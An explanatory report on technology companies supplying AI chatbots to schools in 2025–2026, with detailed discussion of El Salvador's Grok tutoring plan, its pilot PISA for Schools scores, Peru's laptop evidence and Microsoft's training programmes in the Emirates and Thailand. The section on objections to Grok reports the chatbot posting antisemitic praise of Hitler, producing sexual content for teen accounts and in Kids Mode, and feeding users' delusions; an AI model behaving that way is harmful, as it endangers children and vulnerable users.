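# Technology companies' race to supply AI tools to schools, 2025–2026

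## What AI companies offer schools, and why governments are buying

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and a chatbot is a generative AI program that people type or speak to. When pupils began doing homework with OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, many schools saw chatbots as cheating tools and tried to block them. By 2025 AI companies were supplying chatbots directly to schools, often free and with training for teachers, and governments were accepting their offers. The main suppliers are OpenAI, Google (whose chatbot is Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Grok).

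In *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, a New York Times article, Singer (2026) listed Microsoft's agreements in the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, OpenAI's in Kazakhstan and India, and xAI's with El Salvador. The article also listed national programmes in Estonia and Iceland, and the arrival of Gemini and Copilot in two large Florida school systems, Miami-Dade and Broward County. Less than three weeks later, *Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers* (Axios, 2026) reported that all three companies had made new offers to schools within seven days.

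### What a school receives

Schools usually get an education edition of a chatbot rather than the version a pupil can open at home. The underlying model can be the same. OpenAI, for example, gives teachers its flagship model. The editions differ in who may log in, what the school's administrators can switch off, and what the data terms let the company do with conversations.

Consumer and education editions differ most clearly in how they establish a user's age. A company that serves the general public has to ask users how old they are, or guess. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a consumer version for 13- to 17-year-olds, launched that August, that does both. In an education edition, the school issues the accounts and an administrator sets the age. Google treats everyone at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator marks them as an adult. According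 to Google's *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025), school accounts of any age can use Gemini, with stricter content rules for under-18s, a short introduction to AI literacy (knowing what AI tools can do, where they fail and how to check them) and an automatic check against Google Search the first time a user asks a factual question. Microsoft is more restrictive, blocking Copilot for children under 13 and leaving it off for those aged 13 to 17 until the school's administrator turns it on, according to its *Role-based onboarding with the Study and Learn Agent*.

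The data terms also differ between public and school products. According to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu and Public ChatGPT Feature Comparison*, which the University of Colorado wrote for its own staff, OpenAI trains its models on conversations in the public version by default, but not on those in ChatGPT Edu, its edition for schools and universities. Google and Anthropic make similar commitments for their school products. Other people can still read conversations in some cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* allows authorised employees to open stored conversations for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and outside contractors to review them for misuse. Under Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*, a district that runs its own Claude organisation can turn on a tool that lets it read or delete any member's chats.

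AI companies also offer study mode, a setting that makes a chatbot reply with questions and hints instead of finished answers. It is meant to reduce cognitive offloading, which means leaving to a tool the mental work through which one would have learned. Anthropic's education lead, Drew Bent, told Tech Brew (2025) that students in the company's focus groups kept using the phrase "brain rot" for what happens when they paste in an assignment and take the answer. OpenAI introduced its study mode in July 2025. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote standing instructions for the existing model with help from teachers and learning scientists, but had not yet trained the behaviour into the model itself. It warned of inconsistent behaviour and mistakes as a result. OpenAI designed the mode with college students in mind, and students can turn it off mid-conversation.

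The weak point of most study modes is that pupils can leave them. Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview* describes a firmer approach, in which every new conversation on a school pupil's account opens in the study setting by default. But pupils can still switch to ordinary Copilot if their school permits it, and Microsoft states that "pre-selected does not mean required". A tired pupil working late at night is especially likely to switch. OpenAI's newer teen version partly addresses this by showing reminders when a user seems to be avoiding an assignment and letting parents set hours when study mode is on by default, but it is a product for home use.

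Many of the offers include only teacher-facing tools, which staff use for planning, marking or administration. ChatGPT for Teachers and Claude for Teachers, both free to American school staff until mid-2028, exclude pupils. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) announced the addition of 55 school systems in 20 states, with more than 100,000 educators and staff but no pupils. Google and Microsoft also supply student-facing tools, which pupils use themselves. Headline figures are hard to compare because they count different groups. Microsoft's 200,000 for the Emirates includes both students and educators, OpenAI's 165,000 for Kazakhstan includes only educators, and xAI's million for El Salvador is the number of pupils it plans to reach over two years.

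### Who decides

In a centralised school system, one agreement can cover a whole country. xAI (2025) announced its programme jointly with El Salvador's government, for more than 5,000 public schools, and Microsoft's partner in Thailand is the Ministry of Education. In the United States, by contrast, states and school districts (the local bodies that run public schools) typically decide what to teach, and districts make most of the purchases, so companies have to win over districts one at a time. Districts can also change course quickly. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026) reported that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts, both imposed sweeping restrictions on pupils' use of AI within a single week in September 2026.

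Many decisions about using AI in schools are made below the level of government, or by default. American teachers can sign up for Claude for Teachers on their own with a school email address. Anthropic tells them to leave out anything that identifies a pupil unless the school or district has authorised it. More than half of the teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI.

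### The arguments for and against

Supporters usually begin with the time AI could save teachers. OECD (2026), from the group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests, includes a 31% cut in the time secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources. Third Way, an American think tank, reports that teachers who use AI say it saves them almost six hours a week. The English figure is more modest because it covers only planning. The American figure is based on teachers' own estimates and includes only those who use AI.

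The larger hope is that AI can give each pupil a personal tutor. Tutored pupils do much better, but few families can pay for a tutor, and a chatbot costs little per child. xAI says its system will adjust to each pupil's pace and mastery, in both cities and rural villages. Third Way expects the biggest gains in poor areas, where children are least likely to have a human tutor, provided there are safeguards and the tools are implemented well. The research behind this hope concerns human tutors, so it doesn't show whether software has the same effect. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, makes a narrower case that may be easier to defend: tools that let teachers adapt lessons help pupils who have special needs or are still learning English.

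Some technology executives also say that children should learn to use AI at school because they will enter an economy that runs on it. Other supporters make a more modest argument, that pupils are using chatbots anyway and schools can choose only how well prepared their teachers are. Amy Loyd, who runs the education group All4Ed, argued along these lines in Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026).

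Others see the same use of AI as a reason for caution. Chatbots state errors confidently and make cheating easy, and researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University have found that they may weaken critical thinking. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 55% of teachers said that students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said that it makes it harder to judge what students actually know. Mote, a witness before the US Senate committee that covers education, objected that most software companies sell to schools was never designed for education, and that school systems take consumer tools because they are cheap and well known. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* adds that schools are buying quickly, often with little independent evidence on long-term learning. The suppliers partly agree. Bent told Singer that these products now need to be "backed by outcomes".

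### One Laptop per Child

People on both sides of this argument cite One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, started in 2005 to give poor children around the world a sturdy $100 laptop. Governments paid about $200 for each one. According to Parenting for Digital Future's *Inside the digital society* (2021), the programme's proponents believed that children with laptops would teach themselves, and they provided no interface or backup for teachers. Peru took about 902,000 laptops, more than any other country. At $200 each, that comes to roughly $180 million, at a time when Peru was spending about $438 a year on each primary pupil.

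Peru also produced the best evidence, because researchers there could run randomized trials. These trials assign people or schools by lot to receive something or not, so researchers can attribute later differences to it. Researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare results across different tests. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about four others.

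*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 209 rural schools that received laptops in 2009 with 110 that did not, after about 15 months. In the laptop schools, 82% of pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26% in the others. The laptops had no detectable effect on maths and language scores. The estimated effect was 0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.055, so the trial could have missed a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation but is unlikely to have missed a large one.

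The cognitive results were less clear. On tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, pupils with laptops scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on average, which Cristia and colleagues equate to five months of normal development. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that if the laptops had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually require fewer than five. In the journal version, Cristia and colleagues (2017) called this evidence inconclusive, a caveat that Singer's one-sentence summary of the Peruvian research omits.

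Fifteen months is a short time to judge a school reform, and teachers might have needed years to learn how to use the laptops well. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility in a different set of 531 Peruvian schools, 296 of them with laptops, using records up to 2019. Second-graders' results did not improve as the years passed, and Cueto and colleagues ruled out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools found that pupils had become much better at operating this particular laptop, by 0.40 standard deviations, but no better at using the internet, which most of them did not have. The earlier cognitive gain did not reappear. Some schools in the comparison group acquired laptops after 2011, which could obscure an effect, but the findings hold for the earlier years, when the gap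 in access was wider.

Whether the laptops did any harm is less certain. The 2024 paper reported that the share of pupils finishing primary school on time was 2.2 percentage points lower in the laptop schools, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, reports no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school or on entering university. It still reports some evidence that the share of pupils moving up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools.

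Vosloo (2025), a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, used the laptop programme as a warning about AI. In *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity*, Vosloo wrote that the programme had led to "wasted expenditure and poor learning outcomes", and that unguided use of AI "may actively deskill students and teachers". The second claim drew on an experiment with 150 people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Those who used AI freely offloaded their thinking, while those who followed a structured routine of pausing and testing their assumptions did so much less. Vosloo favours AI in African schools, provided that teachers have training and the systems suit local languages and curricula, but criticises the habit of supplying the technology first.

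The Peruvian result is weak evidence of what chatbots will do, though. The laptops had almost no internet access and carried 39 fixed programs, with little directly relevant to maths or language lessons, whereas a chatbot can explain any topic on the syllabus. Internet access alone may have helped. In a study that was not a randomized trial, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) found that Peruvian schools gained 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after they went online.

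Laptops and chatbots also go wrong in different ways. In Peru, lessons carried on much as before, and the laptops were mostly a missed chance. A poll that helped prompt Estonia's national chatbot programme found that more than 90% of the country's high-school students were already using chatbots for schoolwork. An unused laptop wastes money, but a student who has a chatbot write an essay misses the practice the essay was meant to provide. Both the possible gain and the possible damage look larger with chatbots than they did with laptops.

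The importance of what teachers do with the tool does seem to carry over. Brookings, a Washington research institute, cites a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the same software lowered results when it replaced teacher-led time and raised them when pupils used it as a supplement outside school hours. *OLPC's Predictable Failure* (Vota, 2025), by a long-standing critic of the laptop programme, blames the laptops' failure on the lack of proper teacher training and argues that schools are repeating the mistake with ChatGPT.

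Peru's government did plan a 40-hour course for teachers, and those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely than the others to report having had training. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) found that the training made no significant difference to their digital skills, and that they used computers in class only slightly more. Microsoft has promised AI training to 150,000 teachers in Thailand, and Anthropic has promised tools and training to more than 100,000 educators across 63 countries. Peru's experience suggests that the number of teachers trained is a poor measure of whether such programs work.

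## El Salvador: xAI's Grok and AI tutors for a million pupils

On 11 December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to put Grok into more than 5,000 public schools within two years. Over a million pupils would get an AI tutor, software that uses a generative model to set work, explain material and give feedback to one pupil at a time. Nine months later, President Nayib Bukele said that pupils in 171 Salvadoran schools with AI tutors had scored about as well as the average German or Swede on an international test.

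The second announcement can't be read as the outcome of the first, because the 171 schools started before the xAI agreement and the programme also involves tutoring software from at least two other companies. The test also can't separate the effect of the tutors from the effects of everything else the government changed in those schools.

### The agreement with xAI

xAI said that it would develop the tutor together with the government and fit it to the national curriculum. Teachers would use xAI's tools to plan lessons and grade work, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*. The partners also promised to produce methods and datasets that would guide the use of AI in classrooms elsewhere. Bukele called El Salvador "a testbed for innovation", and the announcement closes with an email address for other governments that want a similar project.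 For xAI, a country of about six million people is partly a demonstration.

Bukele had taken risks on new technology before. In 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and in 2025, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, its legislature made accepting it voluntary. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) discusses the xAI deal alongside the government's 2023 agreement with Google to support the digital overhaul of public services. A month before the Grok announcement, Bukele presented another project with Google, an app that offers free online medical consultations in which AI assists the doctors.

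The xAI announcement leaves out most of what a school or a parent would want to know, including the price, whether xAI is selling Grok to the government or giving it away, what devices pupils will use, and how schools without a reliable internet connection will take part. Particle's *El Salvador, xAI Set Two-Year Rollout of Grok Tutors*, a news aggregator's summary from the same week, listed audits and data protection among the details still to come.

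The lack of data terms in xAI's announcement probably matters most. Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, xAI does not promise there to keep school conversations out of model training, and it lists datasets among the project's outputs. These could be harmless collections of exercises and curriculum material, or records of a million children's conversations with a chatbot. The announcement doesn't say what the datasets will contain, who will own them, or whether xAI may use them to train later versions of Grok.

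BABL AI's *xAI and El Salvador Launch National AI Tutoring Initiative for Public Schools* reports that the two partners plan to jointly develop "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks". The supplier and its customer will therefore write the rules for checking their own project, which they announced before those rules existed. An outside auditor with the power to publish its findings would be a stronger check.

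El Salvador's last large school technology programme shows why records and audits matter. El Salvador Now's *Computers failed to curb dropout rates* (2026), which describes an independent audit from 2023, reports that at least 1,439 students who had received government computers dropped out of school between 2021 and 2022. Because of the dropouts and the education ministry's poor record-keeping, the auditors could not verify the delivery of thousands of publicly funded devices. That doesn't prove the devices went missing, but a government that can't show where its computers went will also struggle to show how pupils used a chatbot on them.

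### Objections to Grok as a supplier

Grok had a worse public record than its main competitors when it was introduced in schools. Earlier in 2025, xAI had taken down what it called "inappropriate posts" by the chatbot, which appeared to include antisemitic comments praising Adolf Hitler, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday on the day of the announcement. Grok had also referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Critics cited in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* called it an alarming choice for schools and asked who would oversee its safety and its politics. It is fair to ask who oversees the politics of any chatbot that teaches history or civics to a whole country, especially one whose owner is as politically active as Musk.

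Less than seven weeks after the agreement, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published an assessment judging Grok unsafe for teenagers. Its testers used accounts representing teenage users on the mobile app, the website and Grok's account on X, Musk's social network. Grok did not reliably recognise that these users were under 18, which gave them access to the full adult product, including companion characters that engage in erotic roleplay. It responded badly to signs of serious mental illness and built on users' delusions. Even in "Kids Mode", it produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Robbie Torney, the organisation's head of AI assessments, said that all chatbots carry risks but that Grok was "among the worst we've seen".

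The most serious finding was that, since the summer of 2025, people had used Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit fakes of real people without their consent, including illegal images of children. According to Torney, the company responded by putting the feature behind a paywall when it could have removed it. By January 2026 xAI was under investigation over the images. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, wrote that European authorities were using formal investigative and enforcement powers against X and Grok, while US federal agencies had taken little visible action.

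These findings concern the consumer version of Grok, and not all of them apply to a school version. If the ministry issues the accounts, xAI wouldn't have to guess pupils' ages. It could also remove the companions, the image generator and the link to X. The failure of Kids Mode is harder to dismiss, because that was xAI's attempt to make Grok suitable for children. The December announcement mentions safety but describes no separate school edition, so outsiders can't tell which problems xAI has fixed for Salvadoran classrooms.

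Neither xAI nor Bukele's government appears to have directly answered the objections to Grok in schools. Musk said after the antisemitic posts that the chatbot was improving, and the agreement promises responsible use. Common Sense Media's full assessment, *Grok and @grok on X*, calls xAI's response to safety concerns "dismissive". Bukele has preferred to talk about results. At the end of August 2026, days before the test scores came out, Musk posted about Grok in Salvadoran education. Bukele replied that there would be "fantastic news", according to Martínez (2026), *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*.

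### The reform that was already under way

The scores came from a wider reform, the Educational Modernisation Project, which predates the xAI agreement. The project began with ten schools in 2024 and then grew to 171, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The average Salvadoran completes only 7.4 years of education, according to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*.

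In the pilot schools, a digital platform supplements ordinary lessons. Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, describes a tutor that sets exercises, answers questions, repeats explanations and adjusts the work to each pupil's level, so pupils can get help without waiting for the teacher and faster ones can move ahead. The government also trained teachers, supplied materials and equipment, and regularly tested and monitored pupils.

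Much of the money for the next stage comes from abroad. On 31 March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for AprendES, a programme that covers grades 2 to 11 and supports a government plan running to 2031. The bank pays out as the ministry shows progress in learning, the effective use of technology and the running of the school system. This is El Salvador's first loan of this type. The programme includes structured lessons with digital resources, remedial teaching in reading and maths, school connectivity, working devices and regular assessments. The bank's country manager mentioned AI as one of several tools, but the press release doesn't name Grok or any other product.

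The Legislative Assembly ratified the loan with 56 votes, according to Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology*. Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in a public database of development-bank projects, puts the full cost of the programme at $1,065 million. The government has announced education spending of more than $3 billion a year, over 8% of national income, according to Gómez Villegas's *El Salvador alcanza niveles educativos de Suecia y Alemania* (2026). Public money, some of it borrowed, will pay for the connections and devices that any AI tutor needs, but whether any of it goes to xAI has not been disclosed.

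It is hard to find out which tutor ran in which school. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, from a news site that mostly relays the government's account, credits the AI tools to Grok and two education-software companies, the American Kira Learning and the South Korean I Hate Flying Bugs. It doesn't specify how the three divided the work. They may have served different schools or age groups, or Grok may have been added only for the expansion.

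On 5 September 2026 Bukele said that the pilot had been in the 171 schools for just over a year, which puts its start around the middle of 2025, some months before the xAI agreement. Salvadoran schools were on their long end-of-year holiday when xAI and the government announced the agreement. If Grok entered the pilot as soon as lessons resumed, pupils had about five months with it before the June test, but they may not have used it at all by then.

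| Date | Schools | What is known about the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Supplier unclear; before the xAI agreement |
| Around mid-2025 | 171 | Supplier unclear; before the xAI agreement |
| 11 December 2025 | More than 5,000 promised | Grok |
| June 2026 | 171 tested | Grok's share of the teaching unknown |
| September 2026 | More than 1,000 | Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, division of work unknown |

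### The test in June 2026

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, uses a representative sample of each country's pupils. PISA for Schools, a related test for individual schools, reports scores on the same scale, but the OECD doesn't intend the results to represent a whole country. In June 2026, 1,198 pupils in the 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, about seven per school.

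The pupils' results in all three subjects were above the national average and comparable with Germany's and Sweden's 2022 averages, according to *Alumnos salvadoreños destacan en prueba PISA aplicada a 171 escuelas* (Rodas, 2026). Miriam Preckler, the education director of CAF, a Latin American development bank, said the pupils had done better than Germany in some areas.

If the scores are accurate, about 1,200 pupils in Salvadoran public schools can read and do maths at the level of an average German 15-year-old, in a country where 62.8% of the pupils tested in 2022 were low performers. The scores give little evidence of what brought the pupils to that level or how many others could reach it.

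The large gap between these pupils and the rest of the country is one reason for caution. The OECD published the following averages for 2022.

| | Maths | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 343 | 365 | 373 |
| Germany | 475 | 480 | 492 |
| Sweden | 482 | 487 | 494 |

Germany's average score is between 115 and 132 points higher than El Salvador's. The standard deviation in rich countries is close to 100 points on this scale, so to close that gap, the pilot would have had to raise scores by more than one standard deviation in about a year. Education programmes seldom achieve a third of that. Much more likely, the pupils who took the test were already well above the national average when the pilot began.

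The choice of schools is also a reason to read the results with caution. According to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), the government chose the 171 schools because they had adequate buildings and internet connections, and communities willing to adopt the new model. El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026) adds the readiness of the teachers. Bukele has explained that the schools were not picked at random or for their pupils' good marks. A school with good internet, prepared teachers and keen parents is likely to get better results than its neighbours in any year, even without a chatbot. Bukele acknowledged this selection effect.

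The selection of pupils within each school could matter even more, and officials have said less about it. Rodas calls the 1,198 "volunteers", which may mean only that pupils were free to decline, or that the confident ones put themselves forward. If the seven strongest of a school's 50 pupils of the right age volunteered, and ability were normally distributed, those seven would average about one and a half standard deviations above the rest of their school. That could account for much of the gap with Germany without any effect from teaching. This is an extreme case, and nobody has reported that schools sent their best pupils, but the government could settle the matter by publishing how schools selected their seven.

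Chance is a much smaller worry. If the organisers had drawn the 1,198 pupils by lot, the average would have had a margin of error of around ten points, and the gap is more than 100, so a larger group of volunteers would not have made the result more convincing.

El Salvador had also never used PISA for Schools before, so there is no earlier score on the same test from which to measure progress. Nor was there a control group of pupils at similar schools without the programme who took the test in the same month. Such schools existed, since more than 800 joined the programme between June and September, and many of them must already have had reasonable connections and willing staff. The result would be much more informative if a few hundred of their pupils had taken the test before the tutors arrived.

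Researchers studying Peru's laptop programme, by contrast, had comparison schools. If they had tested only volunteers from the best-connected laptop schools and compared them with the national average, the laptops would probably have looked very successful.

### Teachers who came to work

Even with a proper control group, the test would have measured the combined effect of the tutors, training, equipment, materials and closer monitoring that the pilot schools got at about the same time. One side effect, higher teacher attendance, may have been very large. Bukele said that attendance in the pilot schools had risen from 76% to 97%, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising*. The system required teachers to log in and out of the platform, which made absences visible.

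If those figures are right, teachers had been absent about one day in four, and the pilot cut that to about one day in 33. Pupils would have received over a quarter more teaching time, which alone could raise results. A plain electronic register might have had the same effect for much less money. But the figures come from the president, and it isn't clear how anyone measured teacher attendance before the platform began recording it.

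Bukele argues that the programme deserves credit if pupils learn more because it brings teachers back to the classroom. This is a good argument for a minister deciding whether to expand the whole package. It doesn't help another government decide whether to buy Grok, because that government would need to know what the tutor adds in schools where teachers already turn up. Bukele accepts that the data can't show this and that finding out would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers elsewhere have run randomized trials of AI tutors, so this can be done.

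### What Bukele and the World Bank concede

Bukele was more confident in his first post about the results, on 5 September, than in his later ones. He described a pilot that "includes tutors with Artificial Intelligence" and predicted that in a few years El Salvador would inspire the world. After two days of criticism, he conceded most of the points above in a series of posts. Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, reports him saying that the scores are not a national average and don't prove that El Salvador has German or Swedish results or that every school has changed. He also said that the improvement could not be attributed to AI tutors alone.

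His main defence was that the government can give other schools what the 171 had by installing internet connections, improving buildings, training teachers and providing the same technology. That deals with some of the selection problem, but it doesn't make teachers willing to take part. The schools that join last will probably include many whose teachers did not want the programme, and Peru's teachers changed little about their lessons even after training.

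The World Bank made a similar distinction but was more enthusiastic. It called the results surprising and very encouraging, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026), and said that good technical work and rigorous implementation could bring substantial improvement even in the short term. It also warned that the scores covered only the participating schools, and pointed to the coming national PISA results for a broader picture. The bank is knowledgeable but has a stake in the reform, since it is lending half a billion dollars to it.

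The World Bank's board approved AprendES in March, before the pupils sat the test in June. The subheading of Minero's article gets this order wrong when it says that the pilot's results prompted international funding.

### The national scores

The OECD published the PISA 2025 results on 8 September, three days after Bukele's announcement. El Salvador improved slightly in all three subjects, while many other countries declined. *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results*, published by El Salvador in English, reports gains since 2022 of 12 points in science, three in maths and two in reading. It gives the new scores as 385 in maths, 366 in reading and 346 in science.

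The maths and science scores are almost certainly swapped. Subtracting the reported gains gives 2022 scores of 382 in maths and 334 in science, but the OECD published 343 and 373. If the maths score is 346 and the science score is 385, the results match the OECD's figures exactly. The result for reading is one point off, which rounding can explain.

| El Salvador | 2022 | 2025, with maths and science corrected | Reported gain |
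|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 343 | 346 | 3 |
| Reading | 365 | 366 | 2 |
| Science | 373 | 385 | 12 |

The gains in maths and reading are so small that they could easily be due to which pupils were sampled. The rise in science is larger. The country remains well over 100 points below Germany's and Sweden's 2022 averages in each subject, so the pupils who sat the pilot's test in June 2026 did far better than the typical Salvadoran 15-year-old had a year earlier.

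Education Minister Karla Trigueros said the government's reforms, including wider access to devices and the introduction of AI, had contributed to the national improvement. The devices may have helped, but AI can hardly have made much difference. Pupils took PISA 2025 before the Grok agreement existed, when the pilot covered at most 171 of more than 5,000 public schools. Even large gains at every pilot school, about 3% of the total, could have raised the national average by only a few points.

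The OECD also welcomed the results. Tanja Vujicic, who manages PISA for Schools, presented the pilot scores at a school in San Salvador on the day the national results came out. According to Diario La Página's *PISA for Schools destaca resultados excepcionales de 171 centros educativos salvadoreños* (2026), she told the audience that she was one of the few people on her team bringing a country good news. The test also includes questions about pupils' lives, and she said Salvadoran pupils adapted well to change and reported strong support from their teachers, but she worried that support from families was declining.

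### From 171 schools to all of them

The government expanded the programme without waiting for further evidence. More than 1,000 Salvadoran schools had joined by early September 2026, the week New York City announced its ban on AI for younger pupils. Bukele wants the programme in every public school within 18 months, by about March 2028.

To meet that target, the government has to add roughly 220 schools a month. It added more than 800 between June and September, so the pace is possible in principle. But the pilot used the schools that were easiest to equip, and the rest will include many with poor connections or none. *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports Bukele's warning that a larger programme may not repeat the first results, since schools differ in their infrastructure, their teachers and the poverty around them.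 He has said that national assessments will show whether the gains are spreading and that, if they are not, the government will investigate why and make changes.

Individual schools are still joining the programme. On 15 September Bukele announced that a renovated school in the rural district of Los Toles would have internet access and AI tutors from that day, according to Diario La Página's *Nayib Bukele anuncia tutores con inteligencia artificial para nueva escuela* (2026). *Economía e IA* (2026), a column in the opposition-leaning newspaper Diario Co Latino, presented the timing of the announcement, during an economic crisis, as a sign that the president was out of touch.

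The expansion could produce the evidence that the pilot lacks. The ministry can't connect 4,000 schools at once, so some must wait. If it chose at random which schools go first, and tested randomly chosen pupils in both groups, it would learn within a year what the package does for an ordinary school. If it also gave some schools everything except the tutor, it would learn what the tutor adds. AprendES already pays for regular assessments and ties the loan to progress in learning, so much of what a trial needs will be in place anyway. The government has not announced such a trial.

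It is also unclear how the expansion relates to xAI's promise. xAI's two-year period ends in December 2027, about three months before the government's deadline. xAI promised to reach over a million pupils, about twice the 500,000 that Estrategia & Negocios gave in October as the reform's aim. The two figures may count different age groups, or the promise may have been scaled back. Neither xAI nor the government appears to have published how many of the 1,000 schools now use Grok.

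## The United Arab Emirates and Thailand: Microsoft's national training programmes

Microsoft's agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Thailand are mostly about training people to use AI, unlike El Salvador's plan to give every pupil a chatbot. Microsoft has promised a tool to only a small share of the people it counts in these programmes. More than 160,000 teachers in Thailand completed training between October 2025 and March 2026, and about 25,000 educators in the Emirates took a course in May and June 2026. Neither Microsoft nor the two governments appear to have published anything on whether pupils learned more, or on how often anyone in these schools uses Copilot.

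### What Microsoft offered schools in the Emirates

Singer wrote that the Emirati deal covered more than 200,000 students and educators. That figure probably comes from Microsoft's announcement at the start of November 2025 that it would train 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers. Its partners were GEMS Education, the country's largest private school company, and the education authorities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

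Within days, Microsoft (2025) gave a higher total of more than 250,000 and a different breakdown. The country's AI ministry would help it train 30,000 educators and 70,000 students over the next year, and GEMS would account for another 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students. These groups add up to 260,000, though some GEMS teachers and students may be counted twice.

Microsoft gave only one figure for access to its tools. It said almost 10,000 teachers and students in private schools would get Copilot and Learning Accelerators, a set of practice and feedback tools that includes a reading coach. That is about 4% of the total.

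In a mid-2025 statement carried by Zawya, GEMS described wider access to Microsoft's AI platforms and custom AI agents (programs built on a generative model to do a particular job) for lesson planning and assessment. It was piloting the agents in selected schools, with a phased start in the 2025–26 school year. About 5,000 people had begun the structured training, which was for staff and for students aged 13 and over. Microsoft (2025) had announced online sessions in April 2025 for teachers and for students aged 14 to 18 at Dubai's private schools.

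Microsoft's announcement gives no price, contract length or terms for pupils' data, though its agreement with American teachers' unions does cover pupils' data. Microsoft credited the Ministry of Education as a partner, but the ministry doesn't seem to have published an account of the deal. The training with the AI ministry was due by November 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office, the emirate's press office, this training is part of a broader pledge to train a million people in the country by 2027, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made at a meeting with Dubai's crown prince.

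Microsoft and the local company Alef Education trained around 25,000 educators in 710 schools between 11 May and 30 June 2026, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. That is five-sixths of the 30,000 educators promised, if Microsoft counts them towards that target. No comparable figure has appeared for the 70,000 students.

The teachers learned about AI in schools from two companies that sell it, Microsoft and Alef. Alef's AI learning platform serves about two million students in the Emirates, Indonesia and Morocco, and the company has moved it to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as Zawya reported.

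### The data centres

Microsoft announced the school training in the same week that it gave details of a $15.2 billion investment in the Emirates from 2023 to 2029. More than $10 billion of that is for data centres and other infrastructure, and $1.5 billion bought a stake in G42, the country's national AI company. Microsoft calls skills training "a core pillar of our investment in the UAE". The new data centres also run Copilot, so the people Microsoft trains are possible customers for the computing power it is building.

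The training may matter more to Microsoft for building familiarity and goodwill than for filling its data centres. Microsoft estimates that 59.4% of people in the Emirates already use generative AI, the highest share in the world, and says its difficulty there is keeping up with demand. But a company spending billions in a small country has good reason to be useful to its government, and pupils who learn on Copilot could be customers for decades.

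### A compulsory subject, mostly without chatbots

In May 2025, about six months before Microsoft's November announcement, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that government schools would teach AI as a subject from kindergarten to grade 12. The aim was "a deep understanding of AI from a technical perspective" and awareness of its ethics, according to Arab News' *UAE to teach AI in government schools from kindergarten up*. The subject covers about 300,000 pupils, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE moves to embed AI learning across entire school system*. Lessons began that autumn. Khaleej Times (2025) reported that younger pupils had one class every two weeks and the oldest had one a week, taught by more than 1,000 teachers.

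In September 2026 the Cabinet extended the curriculum to every private school. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes lessons on data, algorithms, applications and risks, and mentions "positive results" from a pilot in public schools. The government doesn't appear to have published the evaluation, but it has approved a way to share the curriculum with education ministries around the world.

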